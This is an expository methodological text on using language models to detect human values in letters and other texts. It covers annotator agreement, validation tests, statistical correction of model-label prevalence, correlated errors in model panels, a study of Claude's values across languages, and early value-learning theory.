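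On a six-point scale, the model matched the participant's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Its scores for whole values had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' own. The 63.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because if someone's answer is 4, a random guess between 1 and 6 will be within one point half the time.

The results for individual values show why agreement should be corrected for chance. On self-direction of thought, the model was within one point of participants' ratings 75% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance and here gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.01. Most participants probably rated this value highly, so the model could come close without being able to tell them apart. Kappa was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). It was only 0.15 for tradition, which is discouraging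 for anyone hoping to learn from casual chat whether tradition explains a person's choices.

The model made many errors by treating silence on a subject as evidence that the participant did not value it. One participant rated the security of his country at 5, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. Another rated caring for nature at 6, and the model again gave it a 2, although he had talked about meditation and expected the model to see a connection. The model also relied on trivial details, citing one man's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he did not care about wealth.

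Self-reports can also be wrong, so a gap between a model and a self-report can come from errors in either one. Yun and colleagues showed 20 participants two charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from the model, without saying which was which. Fifteen thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better, and five preferred the model's. One of the five realised she had misread some questions, and another thought that Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle.

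Seeing the model's reasoning can also change what people say about themselves. The participant with the 5 for national security began to agree after reading the model's explanation that he never talked about it, and said he just didn't think about it. Researchers should therefore collect self-reports before showing participants the model's output.

In another part of the study, participants rated how much AI-written answers sounded like them, from 1 to 6. Answers based on their own chats averaged between 4.8 and 5.0 on each type of question. Answers based on random values still averaged 3.4 to 3.7, partly because they were pleasant and general. Since even these answers scored near the middle of the scale, an acceptance rate means little without a comparison. Researchers can get one by mixing labels from other texts in with the model's labels. If reviewers accept 92% of the model's labels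 and 60% of these decoys, the 92% is much weaker evidence than if they accept only 5% of the decoys.

A questionnaire measures what matters to someone in general, which may differ from what they express in a particular text. The care-home writer might rate tradition low overall but make an exception for his mother. For a single letter, it is better to ask the author, since only the author knows what the letter was meant to convey. The ministry could do this with almost no extra work by adding a line to its consultation form that asks people to name, in a few words, what matters most to them about the issue.

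### When disagreement is an error

Researchers who find that a model disagrees with people, or that people disagree with one another, have to decide whether somebody made a mistake. Epstein and colleagues tried to rule out simple misunderstanding in their study of social media posts. Participants went through training on the Schwartz values and had to pass a short test before they started rating. For each post, the researchers then calculated the rank correlation between two sets of ratings across all nineteen values. These are the averages:

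| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One person and off-the-shelf GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| One person and another person | 0.201 |
| One person and the average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| One person and GPT-4o trained on posts with high consensus | 0.294 |
| One person and the trained model, adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

The measure makes agreement look worse than it is. Two people who each see one value in a post, but different ones, score about −0.05, even if the values are neighbours on the circle. The calculation also leaves out posts in which neither person sees any values, although they agree perfectly on these. The rating procedure may have added to the disagreement, because people saw the narrower values only after marking the broader group as present. The comparisons between rows are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

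Part of the disagreement was systematic. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly readers held the value predicted whether they would see it in a post. Epstein and colleagues adjusted the model to each person using that person's answers to 25 questions about posts that had divided an earlier group of raters. The adjustment improved predictions on posts new to the model, which could not happen if the differences between readers were purely random.

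People disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability. Individual ratings of caring typically differed by 1.6 points from the other raters' average, on a scale from 0 to 6. The difference was only 0.4 for personal security, although that may be partly because few posts were about it. Readers of the care-home text would probably disagree about "care" for the same reasons.

*Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) found even less agreement. Five people labelled the values in 50 answers to a survey on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Their agreement on values was 0.014 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several labellers, although they agreed reasonably well on what each answer was about (0.51). A small Llama model predicted each person's value labels better when given ten examples of how that person had labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic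 of the answers. Its average F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.35, and it improved for all five people. Five people are too few to generalise from, but the improvement also suggests that readers have consistent habits.

But habits explain only some of the disagreement. In Epstein and colleagues' results, training on the consensus raised the correlation by 0.13, and adjusting to the individual added only 0.04. Much of the remaining variation could be noise, since participants spent about an hour on the task and some presumably got tired.

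We can reasonably call a disagreement an error when a reader has broken a rule of the task or misread the text, for instance by attributing a brother's concern for safety to the writer. If a reader labels the same text differently a month later, at least one of the labels is weak evidence of how that reader understands it.

A disagreement over a label is more likely to be a real difference in interpretation if the reader keeps the label after rereading the text and definitions, can point to the words that support it, and belongs to a group whose members tend to answer the same way. For example, a Dutch reader might see care in "a son keeps his mother at home" and a Georgian reader might see duty, without either misreading the sentence. Treating only one label as correct would misrepresent one of them, so researchers should report how many readers chose each.

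Discussion can help separate the two cases. One of van der Veek's coders listed transparency as a separate value for a participant. The other argued that it was part of the participant's concern for privacy, and the first coder agreed. But coders sometimes agree just to be polite or to finish the job, so researchers should keep their original labels.

Averaging everyone's labels is a common alternative, and a model can match the average better than individual readers do. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) cites this to justify having a model label values. But an average can completely hide a minority's interpretation. If seven in ten readers see care in a letter and three see duty, a model that chooses the majority label will get a perfect score without reporting duty.

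### A plan for testing an extraction

Before using a model on thousands of letters, the ministry should find out whether its results survive changes that ought not to matter. It needs to decide in advance what would count as failure, and the best yardstick is the finding it wants to report. Suppose it wants to say that filial duty appears in 12 percentage points more letters from one region than from another. The extraction fails if a harmless change can move that gap by 12 points or reverse it. Each test also has its own sign of failure:

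| Test | What to do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Run the same prompt five times and keep a value only if it appears in at least three runs, as Dobrinoiu and colleagues did | Many labels appear in only one or two runs |
| Reworded prompts | Write several prompts that mean the same thing | The order of the regions depends on the wording |
| Other models | Include models from different developers | One developer's models find a difference that the others don't |
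| Translated texts | Label letters in the original language and in translation | The model's labels change where bilingual readers' labels don't |
| Swapped identities | Change only the name and nationality of the author | The same words become "tradition" from a Georgian and "care" from a Dutchman |

If researchers choose the prompt that scores best on one set of letters, they should report its score on a new set, because some of its lead on the first will be luck. If the model's labels change after a letter is translated and bilingual readers' labels change too, the translation has lost some of the meaning, and the change is not the model's error.

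The prompt for the identity test should state whether the model may use background knowledge to infer values. People may also interpret a sentence differently when they know where its author comes from, and sometimes they are right to. If the prompt tells the model to label only what the text states, any systematic change in the labels is a failure. If it allows background knowledge, the ministry should give people the same swapped letters and check whether their labels change as much.

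A model can pass all of these tests and be consistently wrong, so the ministry also has to compare it with blind readers. An F1 score or a kappa doesn't say how good is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a rule for deciding whether a model can take the place of a human annotator. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 texts, and the test then works as follows:

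1. Leave out one annotator, say Anna. For each letter, count how many of the others agree with the model and how many agree with Anna.
2. Calculate the share of letters on which the model matches the others at least as well as Anna does, and the share on which Anna matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance from Anna's share, because human labels cost more time and money. The model beats Anna if its share is significantly higher than the result.
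4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a statistical correction that limits the expected proportion of false wins to 5%.
5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

For example, suppose there are 100 letters, three annotators and an allowance of 0.10, which is subtracted from each annotator's share. Against Anna, the model's share is 0.88 and hers is 0.80, reduced to 0.70, so the model clearly wins. Against Ben, the model's share is 0.80 and his is 0.85, reduced to 0.75. With only 100 letters, the model's lead of 0.05 could easily be chance, so it does not count as a win. The model needs two wins out of three, so the result depends on the third annotator.

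The allowance lets a model pass even if it is slightly worse than a person. Calderon and colleagues leave its size to the researchers, who should set it before they see the results. Calderon and colleagues also suggest requiring the model to get more than half the wins when mistakes would have serious consequences.

In a large consultation, different people usually label different letters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the procedure for this. It repeatedly draws a sample of texts with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and calculates how much agreement changes. The model passes if disagreement grows by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. For example, if people's agreement is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60 and can grow by 0.06, so agreement has to stay above 0.34.

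About 100 texts are often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 sets of text, images, audio and video, and models passed in 71 of 201 cases. When each model used its best prompting method, the number rose to 95. On one set of images with known correct answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

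The test is meaningless if people hardly agree with each other. When human agreement is below 0.1, a model that answers at random can pass, because one more arbitrary answer makes no difference. Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.2. Agreement among the ValueEval annotators was well above this, at 0.486 before curation, but agreement among the five readers of the Dutch survey answers was far below it. If the ministry's readers agree that little, it should improve its definitions or accept that the letters have no shared interpretation for a model to match.

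A pooled test also favours the majority. In simulations where a larger and a smaller group of annotators interpreted the texts differently, a model that followed the larger group often passed. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test separately within each group, with at least three labels per text from each. For the ministry, a model that passes with Dutch readers but fails with Georgian readers has failed, because any difference it reports between the two communities' letters could come from the model. People from the community concerned would have to label those letters, or the ministry could ask the writers.

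## Combining results across many texts

Once a model has passed these tests, the ministry can run it on every letter and add up the labels. The totals will depend on what the ministry counts and will include the model's errors.

### Mentions, texts, authors and people

Suppose 100 authors answer the consultation and each appeals to one value. Sixty send a single letter about filial duty. Thirty write about safety, but one of these is an association of care homes that sends 41 letters. Ten write about affordability, and one of their submissions is a long report that mentions it 151 times. In this made-up case, the leading value changes with the unit:

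| Unit | Affordability | Safety | Filial duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | **160** | 140 | 60 |
| Letters | 10 | **70** | 60 |
| Authors | 10 | 30 | **60** |
| Authors, weighted by age | 10% | **50%** | 40% |

Counting mentions gives more weight to people who write at length, and counting letters to people who write often. Counting authors is usually fairer, but it is less reliable for letter-writing campaigns. If 5,000 people sign the same template, they count as 5,000 authors, even though one person chose the words from which the model extracts a value.

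The last row is meant to describe the population. Of the 80 authors over 60, 56 wrote about filial duty and 16 about safety. Of the 20 younger authors, 4 wrote about filial duty and 14 about safety. If 40% of adults are over 60, each older author should count for 0.5 and each younger one for 3, which puts safety ahead of filial duty.

This weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few people, since 14 younger authors contribute 42 of safety's 50 points. A standard formula for the effective sample size is (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights). Here it gives 100² ÷ 200 = 50, so the 100 authors provide about as much information as 50 equally weighted ones would.

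Weighting also can't represent people whose group sent no letters. If no care-home resident with dementia wrote, the ministry has no letter from that group to weight. Even for groups that did write, weighting assumes that the members who wrote resemble those who didn't, and people who write to ministries probably hold stronger views than their neighbours. To check this, the ministry would have to interview some of the people who didn't write.

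Another option is to divide each value's mentions by the mentions of all values. Yeste and Rosso tried this because some of their annotator teams labelled values much more freely than others, and they reached the same conclusions about languages. But the shares have to add up to 100%, so if a region's texts mention safety more often, the region will appear to care less about duty, even if its texts mention duty just as often as before.

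### Why more texts don't cure a shared error

Suppose a value is present in 10% of texts. The model's recall is 0.605 and its false-positive rate, the share of texts without the value that it labels anyway, is 0.7%. These are roughly the average figures for tradition in Chetvergov and colleagues' experiment. The model then reports:

0.605 × 10% + 0.007 × 90% = 6.05% + 0.63% ≈ 6.7%

The usual 95% interval accounts only for the luck of which texts are in the sample:

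| Number of texts | 95% interval | Includes the true 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2% to 10.1% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 6.2% to 7.2% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 6.6% to 6.7% | No |

Chance variation averages out as texts accumulate, but the model still misses four in ten instances of the value. A larger collection therefore makes the ministry more confident in its figure without correcting this error.

If the ministry knows the model's error rates, it can work backwards. Call the true rate *t*, the observed rate *p*, recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. The calculation above was *p* = *rt* + *f*(1 − *t*), which is the same as *p* = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*t*. Solving for *t* gives:

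*t* = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

With the numbers above, the formula gives (0.0668 − 0.007) ÷ (0.605 − 0.007) = 0.0598 ÷ 0.598, or 10%. This formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, was published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that judge texts.

Without the correction, the same model can overstate how common rare values are. If a value appears in 0.5% of texts, the model reports it in about 1.0%, and seven in ten of those labels are false. This matters for open extraction, where most labels are rare.

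The two kinds of error can also cancel out. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model called Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hateful, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates on a set in which only 20% of the tweets were hateful, its estimate would be about 33%. A correct total on one set of texts is therefore poor evidence that a model's total will be correct on another.

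The correction becomes unstable when recall is close to the false-positive rate (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If recall is 0.15 and the false-positive rate is 0.05, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. Error rates from one set of texts also apply to another only if the model behaves the same way on both, so the ministry shouldn't use rates from short Russian texts for its letters about elderly care.

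The error rates are themselves estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to include their uncertainty in the interval. A simulation can also do this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. Compared with people's labels, the model correctly recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers redrew their 82 papers at random 10,000 times, each time varying the error rates within their margins and applying the correction, and reported the middle 95% of the results. The ministry should redraw authors in this way, rather than individual letters, because 41 letters from one association are not independent evidence.

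### When the errors differ between groups

Suppose a value is present in 20% of letters in each of two languages. The model's recall is 0.8 in one language and 0.5 in the other, and its false-positive rate is 0.7% in both. The model reports the value in 16.6% of letters in the first language and 10.6% in the second. A researcher would see a cultural difference of six percentage points where none exists, and analyzing more letters would make that difference look more certain.

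Correcting both figures with the average recall of 0.65 gives estimates of 24.7% and 15.3%, which widens the false gap to more than nine points. Both figures return to 20% only when each is corrected with the error rates for its own language. More generally, *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that uncorrected estimates are unbiased only if the model's errors average zero in every group the analysis compares. Because models make different errors, the choice of model affects which groups are misrepresented.

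Errors can also hide real differences. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (*r* − *f*). With the error rates for tradition, a true gap of 12 points between regions would be reported as about 7. Yeste and Rosso's trained classifier underestimated differences between languages by about 40%, even after they set its thresholds so that its totals matched the annotators' totals. Dividing the differences by the measured shrinkage restored their average size but made individual differences less accurate. Yeste and Rosso also prompted language models, but no correction brought those models' group differences as close to the experts' labels as the classifier's counts were.

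A model's error rate can also depend on whose labels count as correct. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of individual annotators from different demographic groups. Error rates were fairly similar across groups in its three datasets, but in the dataset with the largest gap, the model disagreed with 38% of Black annotators' labels and 23% to 30% of other ethnic groups' labels. A correction based on labels pooled from all annotators would mostly reflect how the larger groups read the texts.

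### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

The ministry could avoid these problems by ignoring the model and having people label a random sample of letters. The estimate would be unbiased, but imprecise unless the sample is large. Statisticians have developed methods that use the model's labels to make the estimate more precise and people's labels to remove the bias.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average of the model's labels on all the texts that people have not read. They then measure the model's average error on the texts that people have labelled, which they call the rectifier, and subtract it:

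estimate = (model's average on the unread texts) − (average of model label minus human label on the read texts)

For example, suppose the model has labelled 10,000 letters, and both people and the model have labelled another 1,000. People mark the value as present in 100 of the 1,000 and the model marks it in 67, so the rectifier is 6.7% − 10% = −3.3 percentage points. The model also marks the value in 6.7% of the 10,000 letters, and subtracting the rectifier from that gives an estimate of 10%.

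The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(*A*/1,000 + *B*/10,000). *A* is the variance of the model's errors and *B* is the variance of its labels. If the model is accurate, *A* is small, and the interval is narrower than one from human labels alone. With the error rates for tradition, typical results would be:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 6.7% | 6.2% to 7.2% |
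| 1,000 human labels alone | 10% | 8.1% to 11.9% |
| Correction with recall and false-positive rate | 10% | 8.0% to 12.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | 8.6% to 11.4% |

The earlier correction does no better here than ignoring the model, mainly because 100 letters are too few to estimate recall precisely. Prediction-powered inference is about as precise as human labelling alone would be with 1,770 letters. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), adjusts how much weight the model's labels get, so a poor model does little harm.

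The basic method is valid even if the model is inaccurate, but it requires the labelled and unlabelled texts to be random draws from the same population. If staff label whichever letters arrive first, the rectifier may not apply to the rest. The model must also be independent of the labelled texts, so staff who use the 1,000 labelled letters to improve the prompt need a new labelled sample to estimate the model's errors.

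Design-based supervised learning handles more complicated questions, such as how filial duty varies with an author's age and region together. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, use the human-labelled texts to train a second program, which predicts the human label from the model's label and other information about the text. Each text then gets a corrected score:

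score = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ (probability that people would label this text)

Texts that people didn't label keep their prediction as their score. Suppose people label one letter in ten, and the prediction for a particular letter is 0.3. If people read it and find the value, its score is 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7.3. If they don't find it, the score is −2.7. These scores are meaningless for a single letter but correct on average. A letter that contains the value has a 90% chance of scoring 0.3 and a 10% chance of scoring 7.3, which averages to 1. For a letter without the value, the average is 0. The ministry can therefore use the scores in an ordinary regression on age and region.

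The main requirement is that every text has a known, nonzero probability of being labelled. The probabilities can differ, so the ministry could label half the letters from a small Georgian community and a twentieth of the others. To avoid overfitting, the program that predicts a letter's label must also be trained without that letter.

Egami and colleagues found in a simulation that even when model labels were 90% accurate, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested their method, which combines model and human labels, on real classification tasks with 100 human labels each. For misinformation, where the model was 78% accurate, intervals based on model labels alone contained the true share less than 1% of the time, while the new method's intervals contained it 96% of the time. The new method's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for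 human labels alone. For toxicity, where the model was 57% accurate, the new method's typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. The ministry should expect a similarly small gain for values that models detect badly, such as interpersonal conformity.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared the two approaches. Design-based supervised learning usually made better use of the same number of expert labels, but it sometimes gave erratic estimates, and the researchers found no obvious way to predict when.

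Other methods save people's time. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses the model's confidence to choose which texts people should label, then adjusts for the unequal chances of selection. Staff may also want to check the interval after each batch and stop once it is narrow enough, but ordinary intervals lose their guarantee when the stopping point depends on the results. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals that remain valid in that case.

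All these methods assume that the human labels are correct, which is a strong assumption when the labels concern values. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, allow for unreliable annotators. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert panel decides the correct labels for a random part of that sample. The method uses the panel's decisions to correct the coders' labels, and the coders' labels to correct the model's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the panel's decisions.

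For subjective labels, Chew and Williams define the true label as the one the panel's procedure would assign. A corrected figure of 10% therefore means that these experts, following these rules, would find filial duty in about 10% of the letters. A panel of Georgians might arrive at a different figure, and statistical correction cannot determine which panel is right.

### Why polling several models helps little

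It would be cheaper to replace the human readers with a panel of models and take the majority label. This works well if the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

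number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

For this panel, the effective number of independent models is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more similar models can't raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

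The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best model beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. In the first test, the panel beat its average member, which scored about 68%, so voting can help somewhat when a researcher doesn't know which model is best.

The same pattern appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

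If most models interpret filial duty as care, a majority vote will give the same result. The ministry would learn more from the letters the models disagree on, and could have people read those more often.

In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) show that comparing labels from three or more models can sometimes correct for the models' errors without any human labels. Their method estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the models. It assumes that the models' errors are independent after accounting for the true label and observed features of the text, such as its length, language and subject. They suggest using models from different families with varied prompts, and they provide tests that can detect some violations of this assumption.

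If shared errors remain after that, the method can fail. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that when models' errors are dependent, their reports can't determine the true share of texts with a label, and that outside information about accuracy only narrows that share to a range. When the labels concern values, the models' agreement may also reflect only a shared notion of filial duty.

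### Claude's values across models and languages

The largest study of this kind, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), counts values in Claude's replies across 309,815 conversations in which users gave it a subjective task. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026. The sample was divided equally between three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations per combination. The unit is the conversation, so frequent users count more than occasional ones. Because each language has an equal share, the overall average doesn't describe Claude's typical use.

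The researchers manually grouped the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had extracted, which reduced them to 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in its side of every conversation. Claude also recorded the user's values, the task and the topic, and the researchers controlled for all three. Otherwise, Claude might seem warmer in one language just because its speakers ask for more personal advice.

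Finally, a statistical method looked for values that tend to appear together and arranged them along four axes. Positions in this table are in standard deviations from the average conversation:

| Axis | Typical values at each end | Models | Languages furthest apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14 towards deference, Opus 4.7 is 0.24 towards caution | Arabic; English |
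| Warmth–rigor | Encouragement; accuracy | Sonnet 4.6 is 0.17 towards warmth, both Opus models lean towards rigor | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance; compliance | Opus 4.7 is 0.23 towards depth, Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14 towards brevity | English; Arabic |
| Candor–execution | Intellectual honesty; results orientation | Opus 4.7 leans towards candor, Opus 4.6 towards execution | Dutch; Indonesian |

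Opus 4.7 more often warned about risks without being asked and criticised users' work, while Sonnet 4.6 more often joked, offered comfort and affirmed users' ideas. Languages differed most on warmth–rigor and candor–execution. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

These differences are small. No model's average is more than about a quarter of a standard deviation from the overall average, and the widest gap between two models is 0.38 standard deviations. If the positions roughly follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because each average covers over 100,000 conversations and has a sampling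 error of only about 0.003. The main risk is a systematic error by the labeller, which more conversations would not remove.

The four axes account for 15% of the variation that remained after the controls, so they don't capture most of the differences between conversations. On each axis, about 250 to 280 of the 339 values contribute less than average. A large change in how Claude treats filial piety could therefore barely change its position on any of the four axes.

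The same average position can also result from different mixtures of values. The Decoder notes that more warmth tended to come with less rigor, but that the same conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution. A conversation in the middle of one of these axes may express both ends strongly or neither. Some values count towards more than one axis, such as transparency, which contributes to both rigor and candor.

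Sonnet 4.6 did the labelling, so the bias that Huang and colleagues warned of when Claude judges Claude could affect the comparison between models if Sonnet 4.6 recognises its own style of warmth more easily than Opus 4.7's. If it detects warmth better in Hindi than in Russian, the study could report a false difference between languages, as in the example with recalls of 0.8 and 0.5. The controls don't fully solve this, because Claude also labelled the users' values.

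Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the labeller on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. But an English reply translated into Hindi may lack the polite forms that a reply written in Hindi would contain. According to The Decoder, Anthropic does not rule out some remaining language bias.

Anthropic also notes that the results match how users and its own staff describe the models. This makes it more likely that the axes measure something real, although The Decoder objects that some of these descriptions are Anthropic's own. The match is also only about the models, so it doesn't support the language results. The best way to check those would be to have native speakers label a random sample of conversations in each language, then correct each language's results separately. Privacy makes it difficult to use real conversations, but volunteers could provide some.

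Anthropic doesn't yet know why the languages differ. Differences in the amount and type of training text could be the cause, and Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms. Anthropic also hasn't decided how much of the variation is desirable.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes totals across many texts, such as a ministry, should show how values are distributed among authors and groups as well as which value ranked first. If half of a region's authors put duty above everything and the other half never mention it, "moderate support for duty" doesn't accurately describe any of them.

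The report should also show which values conflict and which ones letter writers choose when that happens. Simple totals leave out these conflicts, and models are likely to undercount them. If a model finds duty and safety with a recall of 0.605 each, and its misses are unrelated, it finds both in only 37% of the letters that contain both, which would make the public look much less torn than it is. Human labelers should label pairs of values as well as single ones, and the ministry should estimate the error rate for pairs directly.

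Every figure should come with an interval that accounts for the model's errors, the uncorrected figure, the unit counted, and the number of human labels from each group. For example: "Filial duty appears in letters from 31% of authors in the north (95% interval 26% to 36%). The model alone reported 20%. Three local readers labelled 400 randomly chosen letters." Readers can then see how much the correction changed the figure and whose judgement it relies on.

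Finally, the ministry should repeat the main comparison under a second framework. If northern letters express more tradition, as Schwartz defines it, they should probably also score higher on authority or loyalty under Moral Foundations Theory. If they don't, the difference may depend on Schwartz's definitions, and the ministry should publish both results. It should also have people label a sample of letters under each framework, because a model that misreads northern letters could do so under both.

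## Whether a model's idea of human values can serve as a target

Once the ministry knows how many letters express filial duty, it might tell an AI system that arranges elderly care to serve the values in the letters. Or it might skip the letters and tell the system to act on "human values", leaving the model's default standard to determine what those values are. In both cases, a description of values becomes the system's target, and a wrong label can lead the system to place an elderly person in the wrong care.

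Researchers worried about how to give an AI human values as a target long before language models could understand ordinary text. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so researchers looked for ways to have the AI infer it.

### What counts as evidence of values

In reinforcement learning, designers specify a reward and a system learns to maximise it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early methods in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They assumed the person being observed behaves optimally and asked which rewards would make that behaviour the best available. Too many rewards pass this test. A reward of zero for everything, for example, fits any behaviour because no alternative would score higher. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule favouring rewards that make the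 observed behaviour better than the alternatives by a wide margin.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) allows any observation to count as evidence. The designer gives the AI a pool of utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes, and a way to update the probability that each one is right. The AI then picks the action with the highest average score:

expected score = sum over the pool of (probability that the function is right) × (score it gives the outcome)

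Suppose the pool contains two functions. "Mother at home" scores home care at 10 and a care home at 0, and "mother safe" scores them at 2 and 10. If the AI gives the first function a probability of 0.7, home care has the higher expected score, 7.6 to 3.0. At 0.3, the care home does, 7.0 to 4.4. The designer has to decide how a sentence in a letter should change that probability. If no function in the pool gives any weight to what the mother wants, no evidence will make the AI consider her wishes.

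Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2016) discusses teaching an AI values from examples that the designer chooses and labels. If every example labelled good shows a mother who is both at home and smiling, the AI can't tell which of the two mattered, so Soares wanted systems that notice such ambiguities and ask about them. He also warned that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

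The most ambitious proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004. Starting from people's present behaviour and opinions, an AI would work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those wishes agree. For the care-home writer, the AI would have to work out what he would want after visiting the homes, reading the accident figures and talking it all over with his mother and brother for years. Nobody can observe that version of him, so the designer has to say what "knowing more" includes, how much reflection is enough and how far people must agree before the AI acts.

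### Behaviour fits too many values

People don't behave optimally, so later researchers assumed that they are *noisily* rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If a son picks home care in nine out of ten such decisions, the estimated gap in value between the two options is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2. But if he underestimates the danger of a fall every time, the method would count that mistake as part of his preference, and more observations would only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong estimate.

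Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the difficulty goes well beyond any particular bias. They describe a person with two parts: a reward function *R*, which represents what the person values, and a planner *p*, which turns values into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and irrationality. Behaviour, *π*, is the product of the two:

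*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer sees only *π*. For any behaviour and any values whatever, some planner connects them. Here are four accounts of the care-home writer, all of which predict everything he does. The first three follow Armstrong and Mindermann's own constructions:

| What he values | How he turns it into choices | What an AI serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what he does, whenever he does it | Picks what he values most | Help him do the same things, mistakes included |
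| Nothing | Behaves this way regardless of his values | Anything at all |
| The opposite of what he does | Always picks what he values least | Move his mother out |
| His mother's welfare and his children's | Mostly sensible, but underrates the risk of a fall | Tell him about the risk |

More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows what he would do in every possible situation.

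Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any account of the man has to contain enough information to generate his behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The first three accounts are barely longer than that, because they add only a short instruction to the behaviour, such as "value whatever this is". The sensible account has to add a great many facts about how people go wrong. In one experiment, the digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

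Suppose, for illustration, that the man's behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, the empty account 1,010 and the sensible account 1,500. A standard simplicity rule halves an account's starting probability for every extra bit, so the empty account starts out 2⁴⁹⁰ times as probable as the sensible one. Both predict his behaviour perfectly, so no observation can change that ratio.

The sensible account can also be reversed, so that the man wants the opposite of everything it lists and errs in the opposite way. This reversal adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity is little help in distinguishing his values from their opposite.

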